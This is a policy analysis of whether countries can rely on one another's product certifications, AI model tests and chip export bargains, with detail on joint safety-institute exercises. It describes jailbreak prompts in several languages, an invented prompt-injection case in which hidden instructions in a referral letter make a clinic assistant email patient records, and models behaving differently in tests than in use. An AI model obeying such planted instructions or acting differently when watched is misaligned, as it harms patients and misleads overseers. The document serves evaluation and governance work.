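*How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (2022) cites an average cost of $250,000 to certify a product and maintain the certificate. Jackson reported the same sum in *The Common Criteria* (2007) and said the process typically took two years. More recently, Patel gave a range of months to years and hundreds of thousands of dollars. These figures are rough but similar in scale.

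A maker of expensive routers can absorb such a cost more easily than a start-up with a cheap sensor. According to *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022), the sensor's technology may even be obsolete by the time the certificate arrives. Recognition saves the company from paying for a second and third evaluation, but doesn't reduce the cost of the first.

Certified products have also had serious flaws. One, ROCA, let attackers work out secret encryption keys from public ones in chips that had passed evaluation at high levels. Patel recounts how researchers defeated a certified keypad for bank-card PINs by making a hole in the casing and pushing a paperclip through it to tap a wire inside. *sec-certs* (2023) went beyond individual cases by matching certificates with a US government database of known vulnerabilities.

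The known failures do not show that certification is useless, because they offer no comparison with similar uncertified products. Jackson quotes a security specialist who believed that such schemes do produce more secure products. But a certificate at a high level does not rule out a serious flaw, and a government that accepts one from abroad also accepts any flaws the foreign laboratory missed.

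The payment system may explain some of the misses. The manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory, so a laboratory that searches too thoroughly could lose customers. Patel adds that the search for weaknesses is the hardest part of an evaluation to prescribe, and that its depth depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time.

Updates cause a different problem. In July 2026 the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warned on its Common Criteria page of a vulnerability in Cisco routers running a particular software version. If a router's certificate names the vulnerable version, a hospital has to leave the vulnerability unrepaired to keep running the certified product. Members can extend a certificate to a slightly changed version, but Patel says attackers move faster than this process.

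Since June 2019, certificates have moved to an archive after five years unless somebody extends them. This removes very old certificates from the list but does little for a buyer whose certified router recently became vulnerable.

### The EU–US agreement of 1998

In a 1998 agreement, the EU and the United States tried to recognise each other's testing across several industries at once. The annexes on telecommunications equipment and electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with one another) worked. The other four, on electrical safety, recreational boats, medical devices and inspections of medicine factories, were still not operating in 2016.

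The working annexes had an advantage because a laboratory can measure a device's radio emissions and compare them with a fixed limit, so a regulator has little need to trust anyone's judgement. Electrical safety looks almost as measurable, but that annex stalled because the US workplace safety regulator insisted on assessing European laboratories itself. The medical device annex never got beyond its trial stage.

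Medicine inspections took longest. An inspector has to judge whether a factory's staff follow good procedures when no inspector is there. The agreement gave the two sides three years to assess each other's inspectorates, but the deadline passed without general recognition. The two sides negotiated a new annex in 2017, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then assessed each EU country's inspectorate separately. It recognised the first eight that November and the last in July 2019, 21 years after the original agreement was signed.

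The FDA could at least compare the European inspectors with its own, who had done the same job for decades, but governments that want to recognise one another's judgements about AI have much less experience to compare.

### Accreditation through ILAC and IAF

In most countries, a national accreditation body decides whether a laboratory is competent by checking its staff, equipment and methods. Two international networks let these bodies accept one another's decisions. ILAC, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation, deals mainly with laboratories and inspection bodies. IAF, the International Accreditation Forum, deals with organisations that issue certificates. In both, members audit one another before they sign a recognition arrangement.

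If a signatory accredits a laboratory in Nairobi to test water, for example, other signatories should consider it as competent as the laboratories they accredit themselves. A regulator abroad may still refuse its results. Accreditation covers particular kinds of test, so the laboratory could not use its water-testing accreditation to vouch for software.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), an index published in Beijing in November, includes these networks in its assessment of 24 countries. One of its 22 indicators covers mutual recognition of certification, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement. The first of that indicator's six criteria is whether a country's accreditation body has signed an IAF or ILAC arrangement. Fewer than 30 per cent of the countries, or at most seven, have "relatively stable arrangements" for the indicator as a whole.

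That result is very weak evidence about accreditation. A country that has signed but meets none of the other five criteria falls into the lowest tier, while one that has not signed can reach the second-highest, for example by joining a cross-border investigation, ruling on a foreign AI provider and handling complaints from abroad. The low scores therefore suggest a shortage of joint enforcement, but not necessarily of accredited laboratories.

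### Forty-five agreements or one

Governments could also recognise one another's tests in pairs. The number of agreements that *n* governments need is

*n* × (*n* − 1) ÷ 2

so ten governments need 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45, and an eleventh has to negotiate ten more. The 36 members of the CCRA would need 630. With a shared arrangement, they all sign the same text.

The reduction in audits may matter more. If each of the 18 issuers had to satisfy the other 35 members separately, they would also need 630 checks (18 × 35). Shared audits reduce this to 18 in each round. A country with three specialists could not take part in a system of separate checks, but it can read the results of a shared audit.

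Mutual recognition makes every member depend on the weakest issuer, because a company may take its product there. Members who worry about this can expel an issuer, which is diplomatically awkward, or limit what they accept from every issuer, as they chose to do in 2014. Ten governments with very similar standards might therefore get more out of a small arrangement than 36 get out of a large one, as the European members did with SOG-IS.

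### What would suit a fast-changing AI model

Accept-only membership would carry over well to AI. A country such as Kenya could join an AI arrangement, accept other members' certificates and help write the requirements long before it could run an evaluation itself. Shared audits and a public list of certificates would carry over too. Members would need a common text like a collaborative protection profile from the start, since the CCRA's experience suggests they would otherwise stop trusting one another's results.

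Certifying a fixed version would not carry over well to frontier AI. If an evaluation took nine months and a developer released a new model every three, customers would be using a model three releases newer than the certified one by the time the certificate arrived. Shortening the evaluation would help, but a model's behavior can also change between releases. An evaluator can identify the file of weights exactly, but the same weights behave differently when the developer gives them new instructions or tools. A useful certificate would have to specify those instructions and tools as well, and it would expire whenever they changed substantially.

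Patel raises a more basic difficulty. A protection profile works because a laboratory can check each item on a list, such as the encryption methods that a firewall should support. But a machine-learning system's behaviour comes from training, and people discover its typical failures later.

As an alternative, Patel considers certifying the process that produces each version and examining only a sample of the versions. For AI, a government would certify how a developer checks and releases its models. That certificate could stay valid through many releases, but a hospital would learn less from it about the model it uses. Duties that continue after certification could partly make up for this. Under the EUCC, monitoring and rules on handling and disclosing vulnerabilities apply for as long as a product's certificate is valid.

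Even a well-designed arrangement would give an importing country little reason to pass an AI law. Ethiopia could join the CCRA without requiring anyone to buy certified firewalls. AI certificates would probably begin to matter as firewall certificates do, once a few large buyers, such as health ministries and central banks, refused to buy models without them.

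## Safety institutes: can one country rely on another's model tests?

Britain's AI Security Institute and similar bodies elsewhere already test advanced AI models. Kenya could use their published results under its own law without anyone's permission, so a hospital in Nairobi that wants a tested model does not have to wait for a certification scheme. This unilateral reliance would spare Kenya the cost of a full laboratory, as long as Kenyan officials understood the results and the foreign institutes still had access to the models.

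### The network and its new name

Ten governments and public bodies coordinate their testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the name changed after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and the UK took over as coordinator.

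The network has dropped the word "safety" from its name and now concentrates on the science of measurement. It aims to build "internationally recognised approaches" to testing, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. This narrower purpose may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay. The American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), hosted the San Diego meeting. Its parent agency, NIST (2026), says CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

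The network's published advice does not oblige Kenya and Japan to accept each other's tests. But Kenya takes part in the technical work, which gives it some influence over methods it may later have to rely on.

### Three joint tests

In October and November 2024, teams from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran the same public tests on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports their scores on school maths problems and on a reading test in which some questions cannot be answered from the text.

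| Team | Maths, first result (%) | Maths, after corrections (%) | Reading (F1, %) | Prompting in the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic instructions, four worked examples |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic instructions, no examples |
| United States | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

The maths scores differed because of the software. The teams compared code and transcripts and found that their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on how much the model could write. Once they corrected this, the scores nearly agreed.

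In the reading test, the teams prompted the model differently on purpose, to see how much this mattered. The F1 score measures how closely the model's words match the correct answer:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the correct answer, and recall is the share of the correct answer's words that the model gives. If the correct answer is "Lake Victoria" and the model writes "near Lake Victoria", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8.

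A ministry that required an average score of 80% would have accepted the model on the American evidence and rejected it on the British or Singaporean evidence. The American and British scores were 9.4 points apart, although their stated margins of error were only 0.3 and 0.4 points respectively. Such margins cover chance variation within one test set-up, but not the effect of using a different one.

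The second exercise, in February 2025, examined whether safeguards work in different languages. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine other languages, including Swahili, and gave them to two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and "jailbreaks", which try to get around a model's safeguards. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that on average 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were usually somewhat worse than in English. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points within a single category, so one model's results in Swahili are a poor predictor of another's.

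A third model also graded the answers. Human graders then checked them and disagreed with that model on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. Often the tested model had given a warning and then the harmful information, and the AI grader had let the answer pass.

The third exercise tested agents, which can use tools such as email or a web browser. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages, all involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks. The agents' tools were simulated. Of the two models, one behaved safely in about 46% of tasks and the other in about 23%. The AI graders were less reliable than before, disagreeing with people in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language.

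In another part of the exercise, British, EU and Australian teams gave two further models ten attempts at each of 119 hacking challenges and varied the settings. Doubling the text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, barely improved its success rate. A higher "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, reduced Model E's success but not Model F's, according to the full report. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise*, a shorter account of the same work, reverses the two models, so a regulator who had read only that summary would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both.

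These exercises improved the institutes' methods but gave buyers little they could use. The second report names its two models but does not match them to their scores, and the third does not name its models. The later exercises also provide less evidence about how national teams differ, because Singapore ran most of the language tests itself. The United States took part in the first exercise but is not listed as a participant in the other two.

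### The guidance of July 2026

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice* (2026), which addresses many of the problems that the joint tests exposed. Under the guidance, evaluators should decide what they want to measure before they begin and apply the same scoring rules to every model. They should record the exact model version, the company that runs it, the prompts, the settings and the version of their own code. They should also keep full transcripts and report uncertainty.

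Part of the guidance covers "elicitation", which means drawing out what a model can do. An evaluator who keeps rewriting prompts until the score rises may end up with prompts that work only on those questions. The guidance therefore recommends splitting the questions into three sets: a handful for exploring, 70 to 80% for adjusting the prompts, and 20 to 30% held back until the final run.

This protects against inflated scores but makes the final result less precise. With 200 questions, an evaluator might use 4 to explore, 150 to adjust the prompts and 46 for the final run. If the model answers 38 of those 46 correctly, its score is 83%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 91%. The document gives the percentages as a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with thousands of questions can reserve many more for the final run.

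The guidance covers only automated tests of a model's abilities that use existing questions. It does not cover tests of safeguards, agents, how a model tends to behave, or how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. It also doesn't explain how to interpret results. Tests of an agent like the one that broke into the Medicare portal would fall outside its scope, as would most tests of whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen. The network sensibly began with the kind of test that is easiest to standardise, but the kinds it postponed cover risks that importing countries have more reason to fear. Members plan to turn to agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

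### Minimum contents for a report that crosses borders

Careful records are of little use abroad if the published report omits them. At their San Diego meeting, the network's members agreed that report templates were useful but not on how flexible they should be. Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard, argued in Tech Policy Press in February 2026 for a "minimum contents" standard. Every evaluation summary would state:

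- which version of the model the evaluators tested;
- what access they had, from "black-box" (sending prompts and reading answers) to "white-box" (examining the model's insides);
- how they drew out its abilities;
- which statistical tests they used;
- which hazards they covered.

A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether the test met its own standard or whether another test was needed. Christoph wanted the EU's AI Office to require this in the model reports it receives from developers, and wanted the network to agree on a common version.

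The proposal requires much less than mutual recognition. Japan and Australia could keep different views of acceptable risk and still read the same summary. In 2024, the proposal would have shown a foreign ministry why the three reading scores differed, though it would not have made them agree. Its main weakness is that someone in the importing country still has to understand the entries.

Christoph builds on two other proposals, one of them from researchers at RAND, an American think tank. They suggested an EU task force on evaluation standards with four goals: internal validity (the test measures what it should), external validity (the result holds outside the test), reproducibility (another team gets the same result) and portability (others can use the method or result elsewhere). The EU's Code of Practice already requires the first three, according to the network's guidance, so portability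 is the only new goal. It is also the one that matters most to an importing country.

The other proposal, AEF-1, is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for evaluators' independence, access and openness. Christoph would combine it with a simple form of accreditation that a new evaluator could complete within six months. That might help with the shortage of qualified evaluators, another problem he identifies, though six months is little time to show good judgement about frontier models.

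The Canadian government would add conflicts of interest to the summary. ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer and explain the test's purpose and limitations. It also warns against publishing everything, because a full account of a successful jailbreak would teach others to repeat it, and future models may train on published questions. It suggests sharing more with trusted governments than with the public, and mentions the network's members as possible recipients. Kenya, as a member, could therefore receive details that a country outside the network would not.

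### One summary, read in Nairobi

Suppose a Kenyan health regulator is considering an AI assistant that reads referral letters and patient records. One danger is that hidden instructions in a letter could make the assistant email the records to a stranger. A foreign institute has tested the underlying model for this. The summary below is invented.

| Item | Entry in the summary | The regulator's reading |
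|---|---|---|
| Model | Version of 3 September, on the developer's own servers | Kenyan clinics would use the November version through a cloud company, so the supplier must explain the differences |
| Access | Black-box, with safeguards on | Similar to a clinic's use, but the testers could not examine why the model obeyed |
| Effort | Two people, five days, publicly known attacks | A skilled attacker might succeed more often |
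| Result | 6 leaks in 200 attempts, or 3%; 95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.4% | The model resists most attacks of this kind |
| Scoring | People read every transcript | No need to worry about errors by an AI grader |
| Languages | English and French | No evidence about Swahili |
| Hazards | Leaks of personal data | No evidence about wrong doses |
| Interests | Government institute with no payment from the developer | No obvious commercial bias |

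The 3% is a rate per attack, and most letters contain no attack. If the clinics received ten letters with attacks a year, the regulator should expect 0.3 leaks a year, or about one every three years. If they received a thousand, it should expect 30. The foreign institute cannot supply the number of attacks, so the regulator would have to estimate it from local experience of fraud.

The regulator could reasonably accept the result for English letters once the supplier had shown that the September findings still applied. For Swahili it would need its own test, which could be quite small and run through an ordinary customer account. If 20 of 200 Swahili attacks succeeded, the confidence interval would run from about 6.6% to 14.9%, which does not overlap with the English interval. If it had tested the same version in the same way, the regulator could conclude that the model was easier to fool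 in Swahili, but it could not conclude anything about doses from either test.

A regulator with three specialists could manage this. It could not easily design the original test or negotiate with the developer itself, so the foreign summary would save it most of the work.

### When a foreign result stops applying

Hospitals usually rent a model instead of running their own copy, and the provider can change it without telling them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system's owner therefore cannot assume that the configuration it approved will stay the same. Two cloud companies may also run the same model differently. For example, one may use less numerical precision to save money, and according to the network's guidance, such differences can noticeably change the model's abilities.

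Like a certificate, a foreign test result would have to expire when the model, its safeguards or its tools changed. Kenya could require suppliers to report such changes. After a small change, repeating a sample of the original test might be enough, but the foreign institute would have to share the questions, which it may want to keep out of future training data.

Local law can also change the right answer to a test question. Canadian graders in the second joint exercise found a prompt about copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The prompt was meant to check whether a model would help someone break the law, but the copyright had expired in Canada. A Kenyan regulator would find similar mismatches in questions about medicines, land or mobile payments. But the country hardly matters when testing whether a model can find flaws in common software.

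Evaluators with deeper access produce more informative results. METR, which tested OpenAI's o3 model, said it had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's broader conclusion that current tests often fail to predict real-world performance. A good foreign result therefore supports going ahead with a careful trial in a few clinics, but it is weak grounds for skipping that trial.

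### Seventeen days without access

In late September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American agencies had reviewed them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

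The reason made some sense, because a model that can find unknown flaws in software is dangerous to American banks and government departments, and the United States might want to fix their software first. But Britain is one of its closest allies, and the British institute probably has more experience testing unreleased models than any other government body outside America. If the United States was willing to make Britain wait, it is unlikely to have put Kenya ahead.

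The administration soon changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count 17 days of interruption and point out that the institute relies on goodwill because it has no legal power to make a company share a model. The dispute showed that the developers' goodwill is not enough, because their home government can ask them to stop sharing models.

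Two days after the reversal, Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security. They will work on compatible standards "to enable recognition" of good security practices, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). They also promised to share more information, using channels of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance for sensitive reports. They promised only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, and the announcement does not commit either country to accept the other's test results.

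The partnership could still save both countries some work. If Britain has tested whether a model can help with cyberattacks, Canada could spend its time on another hazard. But the partnership cannot secure access to American models, because neither government controls them. Kenya does not belong to Five Eyes, so the most sensitive findings would probably not reach it this way.

### Relying on an institute that relies on goodwill

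A delay of 17 days does little harm to a hospital that buys a model six months after its release. The British institute could also test a released model as an ordinary customer, though less thoroughly. But an importing country loses the protection of early testing, which lets the developer fix flaws before anyone uses the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way, and the fixes probably benefited customers everywhere.

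An importing country could spread the risk by accepting results from several institutes. That would help if one institute lost its funding or made a mistake, but much less if the US government asked American developers to withhold their models from all of them. The EU's AI Office is a partial exception because it can demand access by law, and a developer that refused would risk a fine. But it deals with models on the European market, and a developer could respond by delaying its European launch. Foreign tests are most dependable for models that are already available for download, because nobody can withdraw access to them.

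The wording of the importing country's rule also matters. If Kenya barred hospitals from using any model without a test from a listed foreign institute, a dispute between Britain and the United States could keep new models out of Kenyan clinics. If Kenya instead let a foreign test replace some of its own checks, hospitals could still buy a model without a foreign test after a longer local trial. Kenya would have to do more testing under the second rule whenever a foreign institute couldn't get access to a model, but Kenyan officials would still decide whether hospitals could use it. Hospitals could also ask suppliers to keep the last tested version available for a few months so they had something to use during a dispute.

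## Chip export licences: computing power as a reward for adopting rules

An adequacy decision is valuable because the GDPR restricts data exports. The closest equivalent in AI is the US restriction on exporting advanced chips. A company that wants to use these chips in a data centre in Riyadh or Kuala Lumpur may need a licence from the US government, which can waive that requirement for countries it trusts. In principle, it could ask them to adopt AI safety rules in return.

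### How a chip licence works

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that train and run frontier models. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, using machines from the Dutch company ASML and memory that comes largely from South Korea. Several governments could therefore interrupt the supply, but US law applies most widely because it covers chips made abroad with American technology, which includes practically every advanced AI chip made outside China.

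The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues chip export licences. If a Malaysian company orders 2,000 chips, the seller checks whether the chips, the country, the buyer or the intended use triggers a licence requirement. If so, the seller applies to the bureau, which consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The bureau can refuse the licence or grant it with conditions, such as a ban on reselling the chips.

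The bureau measures a chip by its "total processing performance", or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 990 × 16 = 15,840. The strictest controls start at a TPP of 4,800. Newer chips have a higher TPP than the H100, so a limit that allows 50,000 H100s allows fewer of the newer chips.

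### The Diffusion Framework of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration extended the licence requirement worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sorted countries into three groups.

| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | The United States and 18 others, including Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten EU members | No licence for companies based there, if they promised not to pass on the chips or rent out enough of them to train a frontier model |
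| Middle | Most of the world, including Brazil, India, Kenya and the other 17 EU members | Small orders without a licence; larger ones up to a national cap |
| Restricted | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Iran | Almost none |

The cap for a country in the middle group was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. That was still a lot of computing power. If all 50,000 chips trained one model, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 58 days. A single buyer could also import 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

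Data-centre operators could get far more chips by applying for authorised status. By 2027, an authorised operator could have had about 320,000 H100s in one middle-group country, more than six times the national cap. In return, it had to accept "concrete, verifiable, and robust security measures" and disclose its business with governments and armed forces in the restricted group. Companies from trusted countries could get a single authorisation to build almost anywhere, but had to keep at least 75 per cent of their computing power in trusted countries. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

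The framework also let the bureau double a middle-group country's cap if its government gave Washington suitable assurances that it would protect the chips. This resembled an adequacy decision, since a promise by the state benefited every buyer in the country. The idea built on an October 2024 authorisation for data centres, which required the host country to assure the United States that the technology would be "safe and secure", according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2025) described the framework's bargain as access in return for "safety and security mitigations". In practice, the assurances concerned theft and the diversion of chips to forbidden users. They did not require a government to pass a law on testing models or reporting incidents.

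The framework also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it placed no new restrictions on using those models over the internet. A clinic in Nairobi could have kept buying access to an American model.

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework, so no government ever faced the caps in practice. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the announcement came amid protests from industry and American allies. The basic security obligations for authorised operators would have begun only in January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The framework is therefore useful as a design but provides almost no evidence of how governments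 would have responded to it.

### The export rules in December 2026

For the next eighteen months, the worldwide licence requirement remained in the regulations, but the Bureau of Industry and Security enforced it only for certain countries and companies. The bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) confirmed that Chinese companies need a licence even for their operations outside China.

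A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally repealed most of the framework, including the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster explain that it restored licence requirements for several existing country groups, which include China, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam. It also added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in those five countries if the seller meets reporting requirements. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one.

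The rule also restricts renting out chips. Since 2009 the bureau had held that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, so a Chinese company could legally rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies from China or other embargoed countries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as much closer scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres. The rule's stated purpose is to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*,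 2026).

Kenya is in none of the listed groups, so a Kenyan company can generally buy advanced chips without a licence. The United States would therefore offer Kenya little by promising easier access, unless it first restored restrictions. In that respect, access to chips is now less like access to European data than it would have been under the framework.

### Special status for the United Arab Emirates

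The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has come closest to receiving an adequacy decision for chips. In July 2026 the bureau moved it into a group with close American allies (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). Emirati government agencies can now receive advanced chips without a licence. So can two Emirati AI companies, G42 and Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI.

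Other companies in the UAE still need a licence unless they get onto the approved list. The commerce secretary decides on each request within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. They weigh American security and foreign policy interests, including how well the applicant has followed export rules. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply again to keep it.

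The rule bases the UAE's new status on its military partnership with the United States, its investments there of more than $1 trillion, and the export control system it has built. An American export control officer in the UAE helps monitor sensitive trade. Access to chips may have encouraged the UAE to tighten its controls, much as the prospect of an adequacy decision encouraged Japan to write special rules for European data. But the two governments have worked together on technology protection for years, and the UAE had other reasons to please Washington. The rule contains no condition about evaluating models or reporting AI incidents.

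It builds on a May 2025 agreement in which the UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it was building at home. In November 2025 the Commerce Department also authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. It said the companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish the detailed terms. The requirements bind the two companies and do not oblige Saudi Arabia or the UAE to pass an AI law.

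### Export packages and the San Francisco Declaration

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. It supports groups of companies that offer foreign customers a complete package of chips, cloud services, models and applications. Each package must include measures to secure its models and systems, and each group must comply with US export controls. The order does not require the customer's government to regulate AI. Its purpose is to get other countries to use American technology, and extra legal conditions might deter some of them.

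On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, part of an American initiative on AI supply chains called Pax Silica. The partners were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Some early reports left out Singapore and counted only nine signatories. One of these, InternetUA's *9 країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), cites the Financial Times as reporting that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week.

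The signatories promised to protect AI technologies that could give other states a military or intelligence advantage. They also proposed five working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, industrial hubs and technology security. The declaration does not specify how governments will carry out these plans, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). It imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

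Signing did not bring easier access to chips either. The bureau announced the new licence requirement for Singapore on the day Singapore signed.

### The conditions governments and companies have accepted

The published conditions mostly protect the chips themselves or bring business to the United States.

| Arrangement | Diversion control | Physical and cyber security | Investment and supply | AI safety |
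|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre authorisation, October 2024 | Advance vetting of operators | Host government's assurance about the technology | None | None |
| Diffusion Framework, January 2025 (never enforced) | Caps; limits on resale and rented access | Measures for authorised operators and stored model weights | Limits on how much computing power operators could place abroad | None |
| American AI Exports Program, July 2025 | Compliance with export controls | Protection for models and systems | Purchase of an American package | None |
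| Sales to G42 and Humain, November 2025 | Security and reporting terms, details unpublished | Security terms, details unpublished | None published | None published |
| UAE status, July 2026 | National export controls; approved buyers | None stated separately | G42 and Core42 to become American or reapply; earlier pledge to fund US data centres | None |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Promise to prevent unauthorised technology transfer | Promise to protect critical infrastructure | Working group on industrial hubs | None |
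| Export rule, November 2026 | Licences for more countries and for data centres that serve Chinese companies | None | Exemption for American companies in five countries | None |

None of these arrangements publicly required a recipient to adopt rules on model evaluation or incident reporting. An unpublished licence could include a duty to report AI incidents, but that duty would bind a company without changing the host country's law.

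Sales to China follow the same pattern. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in the Federal Register, set terms for exporting certain chips there. A seller may ship at most half as many of these chips to China and Macau as it ships to American customers. The buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. These terms protect American supply and keep out forbidden users.

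### Adding AI rules to the bargain

In 2024, Cullen O'Keefe, an AI law researcher, proposed a broader exchange called "Chips for Peace". The United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with other countries and use their control of chips to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules.

A more modest scheme could adapt the Diffusion Framework's bonus for governments. Washington would again cap each country's imports at, say, 50,000 H100s, and double the cap for a country that passed three rules:

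1. Data-centre operators must report any customer that uses enough computing power to train a frontier model.
2. Operators must report, within 72 hours, the theft of a model's weights or an attack by an AI agent running on their chips.
3. Before hosting a frontier model, operators must obtain a summary of its test results from a recognised safety institute.

The reporting rules suit a country with large data centres. If an agent in an Abu Dhabi data centre starts attacking banks, the operator may notice before the developer in California does. Reports of large training runs would also help the United States, which wants to know who is using its chips. The evaluation rule is less useful, because an American developer can have its model tested at home before sending a copy abroad.

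The bureau could instead put the reporting duties into each operator's licence. That would be quicker, and the bureau could withhold future chips from an operator that broke those duties. But the host government would then have no need to pass a law, just as the US government had none when the EU let American companies certify themselves for data transfers. Doubling a national cap gives the government a reason to pass a law, though it may also tempt the government never to enforce it.

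The United States could not easily take back the reward. If a country repealed its incident law after importing 100,000 chips, the United States could block further sales, but the chips already delivered would keep working. Losing access to new chips would matter more as the old ones aged and the country's companies wanted newer ones. Withdrawing an adequacy decision hurts sooner, because companies send new data every day.

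The biggest obstacle at present is that the US government does not want this bargain. It also has no federal incident-reporting law for frontier developers, so it would be asking other countries for something it lacks. Trump's threat to restrict chip exports over foreign digital rules shows that the US can use chip exports to discourage AI laws as well as reward them, depending on who is in power.

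### Data centres and ordinary customers

At roughly $30,000 per chip, 50,000 H100s would cost $1.5 billion. A government that hopes to host a project of that size has a strong reason to accept conditions, particularly if it has already built the power supply. Permission to import another 50,000 could determine whether a developer expands there or in a neighbouring country.

A country that only wants to use AI needs far less hardware. Consider an invented network of 1,000 Kenyan clinics, each with 100 consultations a day. An assistant that processes 5,000 tokens per consultation would handle 500 million tokens a day. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about two operations per parameter:

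5 × 10⁸ tokens × 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token = 10²⁰ FLOP a day

If one chip sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second in this kind of work, it performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁸ a day, so twelve chips would be enough on average and perhaps fifty at busy times. Even the Diffusion Framework would have let one buyer import far more than fifty without a licence.

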